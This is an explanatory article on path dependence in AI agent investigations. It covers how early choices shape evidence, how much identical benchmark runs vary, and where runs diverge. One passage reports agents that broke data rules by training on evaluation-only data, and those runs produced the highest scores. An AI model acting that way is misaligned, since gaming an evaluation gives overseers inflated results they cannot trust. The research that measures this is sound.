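# Path dependence in investigations by AI agents, and how far to trust their conclusions

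## How an agent's first choices decide what evidence it sees

An investigation by an AI agent is path dependent when what the agent happens to look at early on affects the evidence it sees later and the conclusion it reaches. An agent can attempt the same question twice, with the same model, instructions and available documents, yet open different documents first, follow different leads from them and reach different answers. Each answer may come with real citations and a tidy argument. *Evaluating Stochasticity in Deep Research Agents* (Zhai, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that produces a different risk profile for the same financial instrument each time someone asks. An expert then has to check every attempt by hand, which cancels out the time the agent saved. A lay reader with a medical question is worse off, because they usually cannot check the answers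 at all.

### Agents, scaffolds and runs

An agent is a language model plus a program that lets it act. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an agent as an AI that can plan toward goals and carry out multi-step tasks with uncertain outcomes, under little or no human oversight. The model on its own only turns text into more text. To search the web or open a file, it has to write a request in a fixed format, called a tool call, which other software executes.

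The scaffold is the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, executes the tool calls, and keeps whatever memory the agent has. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes scaffolding as additional software that helps a model perform certain tasks, such as a calculator. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that anyone who evaluates "an agent" is evaluating the model and the scaffold together. In an investigation, the same model may open different files first depending on whether the scaffold's search tool lists them by date or by name.

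A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, from the prompt to the final answer. Its trajectory is the full record of the run: everything the model wrote, every tool call and every result. Most readers get the final answer and never look at the trajectory, which can be very long. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work in real business software, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 175 steps per task while Kimi K2.6 averaged 269. The researchers also restored the software to the same starting state before each run. Otherwise, a difference between two runs might only reflect what an earlier run left behind.

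### Query, result, update, stop

Suppose an online shop goes down shortly after its engineers deploy a new version of the software, and someone asks an agent to find the cause. The agent can read a deployment log, which lists changes to the software, and a network log, which lists traffic and errors between the machines. It works in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from its instructions, the list of tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model replies with either a final message or a tool call. If it replies with a tool call, the scaffold runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model can make hundreds of tool calls before it writes its final message.

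In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever the agent opened first stays there as the run continues. The model therefore chooses its fifth search with the results of the first four in its prompt. When the prompt grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version meant to represent what has happened so far. That version draws only on what the run has gathered, so it includes nothing from a log the agent never opened.

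Zhai and colleagues model the loop mathematically. For a question q, they imagine a list of N findings that could bear on the answer, and they write the agent's knowledge at step t as a row of N zeros and ones, bₜ. A one means that the evidence acquired so far supports the corresponding finding. Every run starts with b₀ all zeros. At each step the agent either stops or draws a query from a probability distribution that depends on q and bₜ. The search engine or file system returns content, the agent condenses it into notes, and the notes update bₜ to bₜ₊₁. The distribution for the next query depends on q and bₜ₊₁.

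For the outage, let the first place in the row stand for "a deployment went out just before the failure" and the second for "a network link was failing". Both runs start at (0, 0). In one, the agent opens the deployment log and moves to (1, 0). In the other, it opens the network log, notices the fault and moves to (0, 1). The two runs then draw their queries from different distributions. At (1, 0), the agent will probably ask what the new version changed, and it may well stop once it has a plausible bug. The model is a simplification, because real agents condition on pages of text and evidence supports a finding more or less strongly. But it shows that history affects both the choice of the next query and the decision to stop.

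The two runs can differ at the first step because a language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations of a text, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the agent has a 70% probability of opening the deployment log first, it will do something else in about three runs out of ten.

### What path dependence means

The term "path dependence" comes from the social sciences, where scholars apply it to technologies, laws and institutions. Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, thought it had become "a trendy way to say that history matters" and set out to make it more precise. For an agent, path dependence can be defined fairly strictly as the dependence of a run's later evidence and conclusion on its early choices, with the question and the available evidence held fixed. If a web page changes between two runs, any difference this causes is not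 path dependence. To limit such differences, Zhai and colleagues used a search service designed to return consistent results for identical queries and completed their experiments within 50 hours.

Page distinguishes early path dependence from sensitivity to initial conditions in chaos theory. In a chaotic system, a tiny change at the start leads to a different future through fixed laws. Under early path dependence, chance events at the start change the probabilities of later events without determining them. Courts, for instance, give weight to their past decisions but still overturn some. An agent is more like a court than a chaotic system. If it starts with the deployment log, it can still turn to the network log, but it is less likely to.

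Page also notes that history can affect what happens at a given moment without affecting where a process ends up. In the American expansion westward, the routes people took in 1849 and 1850 influenced which regions filled up in 1852, but Page supposes that settlers would have reached California with or without the gold strike. Similarly, an agent with unlimited time might reach the same conclusion whichever log it opened first, since it would eventually open both. But runs end, sometimes at a fixed limit. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, allowed their agents 3, 8 or 12 tool calls, depending on the experiment, and then forced an answer. Without such a limit, the agent decides when it has seen enough, based on what it has seen so far.

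An agent's first choices can limit what evidence it sees even if it has no bias toward its first idea, though some of the evidence on early leads does point to such a bias. Page shows that path dependence does not need a self-reinforcing process and that almost any constraint, including a budget, can produce it. An agent that has ten tool calls and uses eight on the deployment has two left for everything else, however well it reasons.

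Path dependence does not always lead to error. Two runs can take different routes and both reach the decisive record, differing only in how long they take. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, use "premature commitment" only for the harmful case, where an agent settles on one interpretation early and thereby shuts out a useful revision. They warn that this cannot be detected from a single answer, and that agreement between runs does not rule it out, because every run may have made the same bad start.

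### The evidence, the reading and the conclusion

When two runs disagree, it helps to find where they first differed. They may have seen different evidence, meaning that they opened or received different parts of what was available. They may have seen the same evidence but interpreted it differently, so that one run treated a log line as a fault and the other treated it as routine noise. Or they may have interpreted it the same way but applied different standards of proof, so that one run named a probable cause and the other did not name a cause without proof.

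Zhai and colleagues measure something close to this. They extract the citations, the individual factual findings and the answer from each final report, and compute how much each varies across runs. In a small test (20 questions, ten runs each), the findings varied more than the citations did, so even when runs cited much the same pages, the agent took different facts from them. These measures match the three levels only loosely, because the citations leave out pages the agent opened but didn't cite, and the findings leave out facts it noticed but didn't report. The trajectory is needed to know what evidence the agent saw in a run.

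Even the trajectory needs careful reading, because an agent can miss a document in several ways. Xiao and Yu distinguish between the documents a search returns, the documents the agent then opens, and cases where it opens the right document but still answers wrongly. In *Before Agents Decide*, Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan (2026) make a related distinction between evidence that is missing and evidence that is present in a form that hides what matters, such as a single decisive line among a hundred thousand lines of network traffic. The agent may have to filter the log, or compare it with one from a normal day, to see why that line matters.

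Kelly's *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* describes a principle called the commutativity of evidence, which holds that, to the extent that reasonable belief depends on one's total evidence, the order in which the evidence arrived should make no difference. Kelly imagines someone who consults two equally reliable authorities, one for a hypothesis and one against it, and dismisses whatever contradicts the opinion formed first. That person ends up believing whichever authority they happened to consult first. Their mistake is in how they interpret the evidence, since the total is the same either way. An agent that opens the deployment log, stops, and blames the deployment may not have made this mistake, because its conclusion may be reasonable given what it saw. The principle rules out effects of order only when the total evidence stays the same, and in a search the order of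 the early steps helps determine what that total will be.

Many tests of language models deliberately leave out the search for evidence. The tester puts all the relevant documents into the prompt and asks for an answer. Every run receives the same evidence, so runs can disagree only in how they read it or what they conclude from it. Such a test can show that a model recognizes the network fault when given both logs, but not whether it would have opened the network log itself. This omission seems to matter in practice. Xiao and Yu found that the order of the first documents affected final answers during active search but had little detectable effect on most models when the prompt contained everything, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

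### The outage in numbers

The figures in this outage example are invented. A network fault caused the outage, and the deployment just before it was a coincidence. The decisive record is in the network log. The agent opens the deployment log first in 70% of runs and the network log first in the other 30%. It finds the decisive record in 20% of the runs that start with the deployment log and 90% of those that start with the network log. Overall, it finds the record in 41% of runs (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41).

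Every run that finds the record answers correctly. Of the runs that miss it, 90% blame the deployment and 10% report that they could not establish a cause. For 1,000 runs this gives:

| Log opened first | Runs | Right (network fault) | Wrong (deployment) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment log | 700 | 140 | 504 | 56 |
| Network log | 300 | 270 | 27 | 3 |
| All runs | 1,000 | 410 | 531 | 59 |

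41% of runs are right, 53.1% are wrong and 5.9% are undecided. If "no cause found" counts as a result, two people who each start one run will get different results about 55% of the time. Starting with the log of recent changes lowers the chance of a correct answer from 90% to 20%, but the choice is easy to defend. Engineers look at recent changes first because they often are the cause.

The example is easier for agents than real investigations in one way, because every run that finds the record reads it correctly. The most common answer is wrong by design, so a vote among the runs would choose it. We also know the correct answer, which the shop's engineers don't.

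The reader has only one report, in which the agent confidently concludes that the deployment caused the outage. It quotes the deployment log accurately, and the times fit. The agent never opened the network log, so the report doesn't mention it, and nothing in the text shows that three in ten runs would have started there. What should the reader believe about the cause of the outage from this report alone?

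## How much identical runs differ on benchmarks

The reader of the outage investigation cannot tell from one report how often another run would have blamed something else. To find out, someone has to run the agent many times, preferably on questions with known answers. Benchmarks make this possible because they are fixed sets of tasks, each with an answer key or an automatic test. Researchers can give an agent the same task ten times and count the successes, but most give it each task once and report the percentage solved.

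### Ten sweeps of the same 500 tasks

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested how reliable that percentage is on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems reported in open-source software projects. In each task, the agent must change the code to fix one problem, and automated tests check whether the fix works. Here, a run is one attempt at one task, and a sweep is one run on each of the 500 tasks.

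The researchers combined three models with two scaffolds. Qwen3-32B is a medium-sized general model, DeepSWE-preview is a version of it with further training in programming, and Devstral-2 is a larger programming model. One scaffold, nano-agent, was the researchers' own minimal program, and the other, R2E-Gym, had more features. They ran each combination at two temperatures. Temperature controls how randomly each next token (a word or part of a word) is chosen, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. They ran ten sweeps of each of the twelve configurations, producing 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls.

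Qwen3-32B solved an average of 23.9% of the R2E-Gym tasks at its recommended temperature, with 21.4% in its worst sweep and 26.4% in its best. Across the twelve configurations, the gap between the best and worst sweeps ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. That gap would tend to widen with more sweeps, so a better measure is the standard deviation, which ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Papers on agents often report improvements of 2 or 3 points based on one sweep of each system, but two sweeps of the same system can easily differ by that much.

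For every pairing of model and scaffold, the standard deviation was at least as large at temperature 0 as at the recommended temperature. At temperature 0, DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent also fell from 31.4% of tasks solved to 20.4%, while Devstral-2 on the same scaffold hardly changed (63.5% and 63.8%).

These models are far weaker than today's best. Both scaffolds also kept the whole history of a run in the prompt, so the experiment did not test what happens when a scaffold replaces the history with a shorter version, as Codex does. But in newer measurements on stronger models, discussed below, identical runs also often end in different results.

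### Solved once and solved every time

In the invented outage example, 41% of runs found the true cause. With five independent runs, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.59⁵, or about 93%, while the chance that all five are right is 0.41⁵, or about 1%. The same agent can therefore look very good or very bad depending on which number its developer publishes.

Both have standard names. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed, each averaged over the tasks. Pass@1 is simply the average success rate of a single run. To estimate them from m runs per task, Bjarnason and colleagues count the successes c on each task and work out what would happen if they picked k of the m runs at random:

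pass@k = average over tasks of [1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)]

pass^k = average over tasks of [C(c, k) / C(m, k)]

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and it is zero when b is larger than a. If an agent solved a task in six of ten runs, any five of the ten must include a success, because only four failed, so the task contributes 100% to pass@5. Only six of the 252 possible sets of five runs consist entirely of successes, so the task contributes 2.4% to pass^5.

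DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of R2E-Gym tasks in a single run (pass@1), 52.9% at least once in five runs (pass@5), and 15.5% in all five (pass^5). The difference between the last two figures, 37.4%, is the share of tasks on which the five runs gave mixed results. Whether a single run solved one of these tasks was a matter of luck.

The figures also show how much the tasks differ in difficulty. If every task had the same 34.4% chance of success, pass@5 would be about 88% and pass^5 about 0.5%. The measured values are much closer together because the agent nearly always solves some tasks and nearly never solves others, so luck matters most for the tasks in between.

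Stronger agents have such tasks too. Devstral-2 on nano-agent had a pass@1 of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. In the office software tests mentioned earlier, Shi and colleagues found that the best of three runs scored about 8 points higher than a single run, on average across four models. Their score gives partial credit, so some of that gain comes from runs that got further without finishing the task.

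### Steady scores from unsteady tasks

An agent whose benchmark score has a standard deviation of only 1.5 points across identical runs can still give different answers to the same task from one run to the next, because luck on individual tasks mostly cancels out in the average.

Suppose an agent solves each task i with probability pᵢ, independently of its results on the others. The result on task i is 1 or 0, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). The score is the average of N such results, so its variance is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) across tasks, divided by N.

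If an agent's score on 500 tasks has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the variance is 0.015² = 0.000225. Multiplying by 500 gives a mean p(1 − p) of 0.1125, where p is the probability that a run succeeds on a given task. The probability that one run succeeds and another fails on the same task is 2p(1 − p), so two runs disagree on about 22% of tasks on average. An agent can therefore score 34% on one run and 35% on the next while more than 100 of its 500 results change.

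The score would not vary much more even if the agent had a 50% chance of solving every task. The mean p(1 − p) would then be 0.25 and two runs would disagree on half the tasks, but the standard deviation of the score would be only √(0.25/500), or 2.2 points. An agent that always solved the same 250 tasks would have the same average score with no variation. One sweep of each would not be enough to tell the two agents apart.

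Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, recommend a statistic that does distinguish them, the intraclass correlation. It splits the variance of the results into a part that comes from differences between tasks and a part that comes from the agent's inconsistency on the same task:

intraclass correlation = variance between tasks / (variance between tasks + variance within tasks)

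The intraclass correlation is 1 for the agent that always solves the same 250 tasks and 0 for the coin-flipper. For DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, the total variance of a single result is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226, and the variance within tasks is the 0.1125 calculated above. The intraclass correlation is therefore about 0.5, although ten sweeps give only a rough estimate.

Mustahsan and colleagues found intraclass correlations from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA, a benchmark of multi-step tasks for assistants, and from about 0.50 to 0.71 on FRAMES, where the answers depend on facts from several documents. At 0.304, about 70% of the variance comes from an agent giving different results on the same question. They argue that anyone replacing one agent with another should trust a gain in accuracy only if the intraclass correlation also rises.

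That rule seems too strict. If an agent always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest, its intraclass correlation is 1. If a new version still always solves the first half and also solves each of the other tasks half of the time, its average rises from 50% to 75%, but its intraclass correlation falls to 0.33. The statistic also depends on the choice of tasks. It will be low on a benchmark made only of tasks that are moderately hard for the agent, and adding very easy and impossible tasks will raise it without any change in the agent.

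### Newer agents and tasks closer to an investigation

Fixing a software bug is only partly an investigation. *UNSATZ* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) presents a test in which the agent has to choose its own evidence. The agent studies a simulated system, such as an ecosystem with two visible populations and some hidden resources. It chooses experiments within a limited budget, then writes a program that models the system, and passes if the program correctly predicts the results of experiments the agent hasn't seen. The researchers generated all 80 systems themselves, so the agent can't remember the answers from its training.

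The researchers ran two of the cheaper agents, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Gemini 3.8 Flash, three times on each system. DeepSeek solved 18, 18 and 16 of the 80 systems. Its first two totals were the same, but in the second attempt it solved six systems that it had failed in the first and failed six that it had solved.

Across both agents, a repeat run succeeded in 49 of the 70 cases where the first run had solved the system (70%) and failed in 234 of the 250 cases where the first run had failed (94%). Failures were therefore more likely to repeat than successes, partly because most of the systems were too hard for these agents.

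The two strongest agents in the test, GPT 6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, each had three runs on 20 of the systems. A repeat run solved the system in 34 of 40 cases (85%) when the earlier run had succeeded, and in 12 of 40 (30%) when it had failed. Their results varied between runs more often than the weaker agents' did, and their intraclass correlations were lower (0.45 and 0.55, against 0.66 and 0.69). They were better at the task, but more of the systems were at the edge of their ability. A more capable model does not necessarily give more repeatable results if people use it for harder questions.

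Some of this variation is not path dependence as defined earlier. Ji and colleagues added fresh measurement noise for every repeat, so the same experiment would have given slightly different readings in two runs. They also had to move 34 of the 80 repeat runs of GPT and Claude to a different provider when their accounts ran out of credit.

A run can also get a different result without having worse evidence. In the main experiment with nine agents, the researchers took the 490 failed runs and fitted the true description of the system to the results of the experiments each agent had chosen. This was enough to pass in 268 of the runs, so those agents had collected adequate evidence but failed to work out what it meant.

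*ORAgentBench* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) has 107 tasks that require an agent to plan things like delivery routes or staff schedules from a folder of business data. DeepSeek V4 Pro attempted each task three times under identical settings. It passed 13.7% of the 34 hard tasks on average, but not the same ones each time. It passed 11 of them at least once and only one in all three runs.

The table compares these results. For rows with three runs per task, the last column comes from counting tasks with mixed results. For the other rows, it comes from the standard deviation of the score, using the calculation above.

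| Agent and tasks | Runs | Average success | At least one success | Every run succeeds | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview on R2E-Gym, 500 software tasks (Bjarnason and colleagues) | 5 | 34.4% | 52.9% | 15.5% | about 22% |
| Devstral-2 on nano-agent, the same tasks | 5 | 63.5% | 76.2% | 49.1% | about 12% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, 107 planning tasks (Li and colleagues) | 3 | 27.1% | 43.9% | 13.1% | 21% |
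| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 80 simulated systems (Ji and colleagues) | 3 | 21.7% | 31.3% | 13.8% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the same systems | 3 | 20.0% | 27.5% | 12.5% | 10% |
| GPT 6 Astra, 20 of the systems | 3 | 61.7% | 80.0% | 40.0% | 27% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, 20 of the systems | 3 | 48.3% | 70.0% | 35.0% | 23% |

In these tests, a second run would have changed the result from pass to fail, or the reverse, between one time in ten and one time in four. Runs may disagree about conclusions more often than that, because two runs that attributed an outage to different wrong causes would both be marked as fails and so count as agreeing.

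### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose two agents truly differ by Δ points and the standard deviation of a sweep is σ for both. After n sweeps of each, the difference between their average scores has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n). The usual test, at the 5% significance level, recognizes a difference if it exceeds 1.96 of these standard deviations. To have an 80% chance of getting past that threshold, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard deviations larger. So Δ has to be at least 2.80 × σ√(2/n), and solving for n gives:

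n ≥ 2 × (2.80 × σ / Δ)² ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

With σ at 1.5 points, detecting a true gain of 2 points takes 15.7 × 0.5625 = 8.8 sweeps of each agent, which rounds up to 9. Detecting a gain of 1 point takes 36, because halving the difference quadruples the number of sweeps needed. On SWE-Bench-Verified, 36 sweeps of each of the two agents come to 36,000 runs.

If each agent is run through only one sweep, the difference between two agents' scores has a standard deviation of 2.1 points. Two copies of the same agent would differ by 2 points or more about 35% of the time. An agent that was 2 points better would still score lower in about one comparison in six.

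Most people who use an agent care about how it does on their own task, not its average over 500 others. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) therefore repeated one task many times in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. The agent had to make a working program better at predicting whether a US flight would leave at least 15 minutes late. The researchers scored each result by its AUC on a million flights the agent had never seen. AUC is the probability that the program rates a randomly chosen late flight as more likely to be late than a randomly chosen punctual one. The original program scored 0.7148.

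One study combined three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Among the runs that followed the rules on using data, the pairings' averages differed by at most 0.0095, while the standard deviation between runs of a single pairing was typically 0.0107. So rerunning the same agent usually changed the result by more than switching agents changed the average.

When the researchers drew three runs from each of two scaffolds on the same model and compared the averages, the weaker scaffold came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. Based on the largest differences they observed between scaffolds on the same model, they estimated that a reliable comparison would take 39 to 113 runs of each. Switching to a larger model improved the average by 0.0091, but the smaller model still won 28% of the time when each had one run.

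Some conclusions from this task were less fragile. All of the runs that followed the rules improved on the original program, though the weakest did so by only 0.0007. A single run was therefore enough to show that the agents could improve the code, although it took dozens to learn which agent improved it most. The number of runs needed depends on how large the effect being sought is compared with the ordinary variation between runs, and questions about small differences may not be answerable.

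The runs also differed in how the agents did the task. In 10 of the 312 runs, the agent broke the data rules, for example by training its program on data meant only for evaluation. The seven highest scores all came from these runs, so anyone who kept only the best result would probably have picked one from a run in which the agent broke the rules.

For ranking agents, running new tasks can be a better use of money than repeating the same ones. Ji and colleagues calculated that three runs on each of 27 systems would estimate an agent's overall success rate with 1.4 to 2.0 times the variance of one run on each of 80 systems, at about the same cost. More than half of the variance in results came from differences in difficulty between the systems, which repeated runs on the same system do not average out. But someone who wants to know whether to trust an agent's answer to a particular question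 has to repeat that question.

### Variation from the judge

All of these comparisons assume that the scoring is consistent, which is usually reasonable with automated tests. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka put the error from their sample of flights at about 0.0005, roughly a twentieth of the standard deviation between runs. But no automated test can decide whether a research report is sound, so researchers often ask another language model to grade it. If that model passes a report once and fails the same report another time, the agent will look less consistent than it is.

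To separate the judge's variation from the agent's, researchers can have the judge grade a fixed set of trajectories repeatedly, so that any variation in the grades comes from the judge. They can then rerun both the agent and the judge and see how much more the scores vary. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did this on 258 tasks in which an agent uses apps for a simulated user who sends it pictures.

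Over three complete repetitions, the standard deviation of the score was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi K2.6. When the judge graded fixed trajectories three times, the standard deviations were 0.95 and 0.79. If the agent's variation and the judge's are independent, their variances add, and subtracting the judge's variance leaves a standard deviation of about 0.75 points for GPT-5.4 itself. For Kimi K2.6, the same subtraction gives a negative variance, which is impossible. Three repetitions are too few to determine how much of the variation comes from each agent, but the judge's share appears not to have been negligible.

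Running the same judge again cannot reveal a consistent bias in its verdicts. Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded on 48.8% of the tasks with Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the judge, and on 58.5% when Qwen 3.5-397B judged the same trajectories. Ma and colleagues found nearly the same ranking of agents with either judge, so the choice of judge affects an agent's measured success rate more than its rank. Sonnet was stricter than human experts, passing 34 of 100 sample trajectories, while a majority of three experts passed 44.

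If two studies report different levels of consistency for the same agent, and each used a judge to grade each run once, the difference may come from the grading. This is less of a problem for the software and simulated-system results above, because those studies used tests and measured predictions to determine whether a run had succeeded.

### Why temperature 0 does not make runs identical

Even at temperature 0, when the software always picks the most probable token, the same prompt often produces different text. This happens because the computer may calculate slightly different probabilities each time.

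Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits, so rounding can make the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 analysis from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives an example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1.

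Thinking Machines found that the main cause of differences between identical runs is batch size, rather than the unpredictable order in which the many parts of a graphics chip finish their work, which had been a common explanation. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The batch size can change how the computer groups its additions, and therefore the last digits of the results. Willison (2025) quotes the company's point that servers without graphics chips have the same problem. Such a tiny change usually has no effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can decide which one ranks first, so other users' requests can affect which file an agent opens.

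Thinking Machines published code that makes the calculation independent of the batch size. With such code, and with tools that always return the same results, two runs at temperature 0 could be identical, which would make it easier to check what an agent did. But the agent's conclusion would still depend on the route it took, and since it would take the same route every time, repeating the run would no longer show what it would have concluded by another route. A small change to the prompt might show this. Bjarnason and colleagues cite several studies in which changes to spacing, punctuation or capital letters greatly affected a model's performance.

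In the trajectories studied, runs of the same task typically diverged within the first 1% of the text. For DeepSWE-preview on nano-agent, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the recommended temperature and 56 at temperature 0, so temperature 0 delayed the first difference but didn't prevent it.

One of their examples comes from Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The task was to change Paginator, a component that divides a long list into pages, so that a program could loop through the pages directly. Qwen3-32B attempted it twice at temperature 0, and the first 93 tokens of its reasoning were the same both times. Then one run continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code".

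After the first phrase, the agent correctly guessed which file it needed and searched only that file, but it inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. After the second phrase, it searched the whole folder, looked at more of the code and made a change that worked.

The example shows that runs with opposite results can begin with a trivial difference in wording, but it does not show that the wording decided the outcome. The agent in the failed run had found the right file and could still have put the code in the right place. Bjarnason and colleagues did not restart the agent many times from each phrase to see how often it went on to succeed. Without such a test, we know only where the texts first differed, and the choice that made the agent fail may have come much later.

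## At which step identical runs separate

Bjarnason and colleagues found that identical runs usually differ in wording almost from the start, so the first different word is a poor guide to why two conclusions differ. To make an agent more consistent, its developers need to know whether its runs separate when it chooses a search, interprets the results or writes the answer. Researchers have looked for that step by comparing recorded trajectories, adding randomness to a single step, and changing only the order in which search results arrive.

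### Comparing recorded trajectories

Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied an agent that answers questions about software products by searching their documentation. The agent decides what to search for, how many searches to send at once and when to stop. The researchers ran each of 739 questions ten times with the same model, tools, documents and settings. For each question, they knew one documentation page that answers it.

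The agent retrieved that page in 61.5% of runs. It found the page in at least one of the ten runs for 69.4% of questions, and in all ten for 50.9%. For the other 18.5%, it found the page in some runs but not others, so whether a user's single run included the right page was partly luck. A simpler system that searched once and then answered found the page about as often (61.8%). Letting the agent plan its own searches therefore didn't improve its chances of finding the page, although a language model acting as judge rated its answers much more complete.

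To find where runs separated, the researchers compared all 33,255 pairs of runs on the same question. A language model judged the two answers not equivalent in 8,092 pairs (24%). For each of these, the researchers lined up the two trajectories and recorded the first step at which the agent acted differently.

A difference in the number of searches, such as three in one run and four in the other, is easy to detect. To compare the wording of searches, the researchers used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two texts use the same words in the same proportions and 0 when they have no words in common. If both runs sent the same number of searches, the researchers paired up the most similar queries and counted the searches as different if the least similar pair scored below 0.40. For the agent's written reasoning, the threshold was 0.45.

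| First difference between the two runs | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tools or document collections | 476 | 5.9% |
| Number of parallel searches in the first round | 1,623 | 20.1% |
| Other differences in searching | 1,932 | 23.9% |
| Reasoning before or after a search | 1,374 | 17.0% |
| One run took more steps | 990 | 12.2% |
| Only the final answer | 1,454 | 18.0% |
| Other | 243 | 3.0% |

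In 43.9% of the pairs, the runs first differed in how the agent searched, and in nearly half of those pairs the difference was in the number of parallel searches in the first round. For a question about usage reports, for instance, the agent began one run with four searches, some of them about audit logs, and another with three, all about administrators' reports and report types.

In the 1,454 pairs where only the final answer differed, the agent had either run practically the same searches both times or not searched at all. In 185 of these pairs, the answers contradicted each other. For example, when asked what a development sandbox is, the agent said in one run that production sandboxes cannot be reset, and in the other that they can, with caution. Comparing the two runs' searches would not have explained the contradiction.

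The table lists the first differences between runs, but these may not have caused the different answers. Gupta and colleagues excluded pairs with equivalent answers, so we can't tell from their figures how often those pairs also began with different numbers of searches. If they did so just as often, the number of searches would not explain why answers differ. The agent also kept searching in 89.8% of the runs in which it had already found the right page, so many of the differences may involve searches it didn't need.

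The method also detects some differences more easily than others. Any change in the number of searches counts, even if an extra search returned nothing new, while a change in wording counts only if it is large enough. In 823 of the pairs listed under searching, the runs had no clear point of separation, only small differences in wording throughout. Without those pairs, the share for searching falls from 43.9% to 33.8%. The researchers did not test other thresholds, and they studied only one system.

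*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) gives some reason to think many first differences are harmless. Six models each attempted 19 small office tasks ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same output for the same input. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order but varied details such as search terms and date formats. Where the order of tools was most consistent, 90.2% of runs succeeded, compared with 61.2% where it was least consistent. Consistency in the details did not predict success. The details may matter more in a longer investigation, because the wording of a search affects which documents the agent sees.

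In the same study, 60% of first differences came in the first two steps, but the agents averaged only about two or three tool calls per task, so there were few later steps at which they could have differed.

The point of separation also depends on the model. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from different paragraphs. Runs of Llama 3.1 70B had separated by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Llama was right 71.7% of the time on questions where its runs separated early and 85.8% where they separated later. But harder questions could cause both early separation and wrong answers, and Mehta notes that such data cannot establish the cause. Across the four models, agreement at the second step predicted a correct answer little or no better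 than chance.

When runs separate also depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) measured how much the search queries overlapped across five runs of the same question, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). On GAIA and FRAMES, the overlap was still above 0.54 in the third round of searching. Runs diverged more on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, where about 78% of failed runs failed because the agent never settled on a good search direction.

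### Adding randomness to one step

Recorded runs show where agents acted differently, but not how much each difference affected the answer. Zhai and colleagues tested those effects experimentally. In their model of the research loop, chance can enter each step through the query, the notes on the results (the summary) or the revision of what the agent has established (the update).

They measure variation with a quantity called total variance. They turn the output of each run into a row of zeros and ones, scale the row to length 1, and take half the average squared distance between the rows of two runs:

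total variance = ½ × E[‖x₁ − x₂‖²]

For answers, this is the probability that two runs answer differently, which would be about 0.55 in the outage example. For findings and citations, it equals 1 minus the average overlap between two runs. The overlap between lists A and B is the number of items they share divided by √(|A| × |B|). If two runs each report ten findings and share four, their overlap is 0.4, so this pair contributes 0.6 to the average.

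The total variance at any step is the sum of the variance inherited from earlier differences between the runs and the new variance from chance during the step. Zhai and colleagues divide the new variance among the query, the summary and the update.

The outage example shows how the first division works. Score a run 1 if the agent finds the decisive record and 0 if it doesn't. The variance of this score is 0.41 × 0.59 = 0.242. Once the agent has opened its first log, its chance of finding the record is either 20% or 90%. The variance between those two chances is:

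0.7 × (0.2 − 0.41)² + 0.3 × (0.9 − 0.41)² = 0.103

The first choice accounts for about 43% of the variance. The remaining variance, 0.139, arises in later steps, because runs that start with the same log can still turn out differently.

Nobody can calculate this exactly for a real agent, because that would require working out every way a run could continue from every point. Instead, Zhai and colleagues set the whole agent to temperature 0 except for one part at one step, which they set to 0.5 or 1. They ran each of 20 questions that require browsing websites ten times in every condition. The table gives the percentage of pairs of runs with different answers, at temperature 0.5 and then at temperature 1.

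| Randomness added to | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 37%, 51% | 36%, 43% | 36%, 34% |
| Summary | 58%, 53% | 36%, 37% | 28%, 30% |
| Update | 59%, 62% | 38%, 40% | 32%, 41% |

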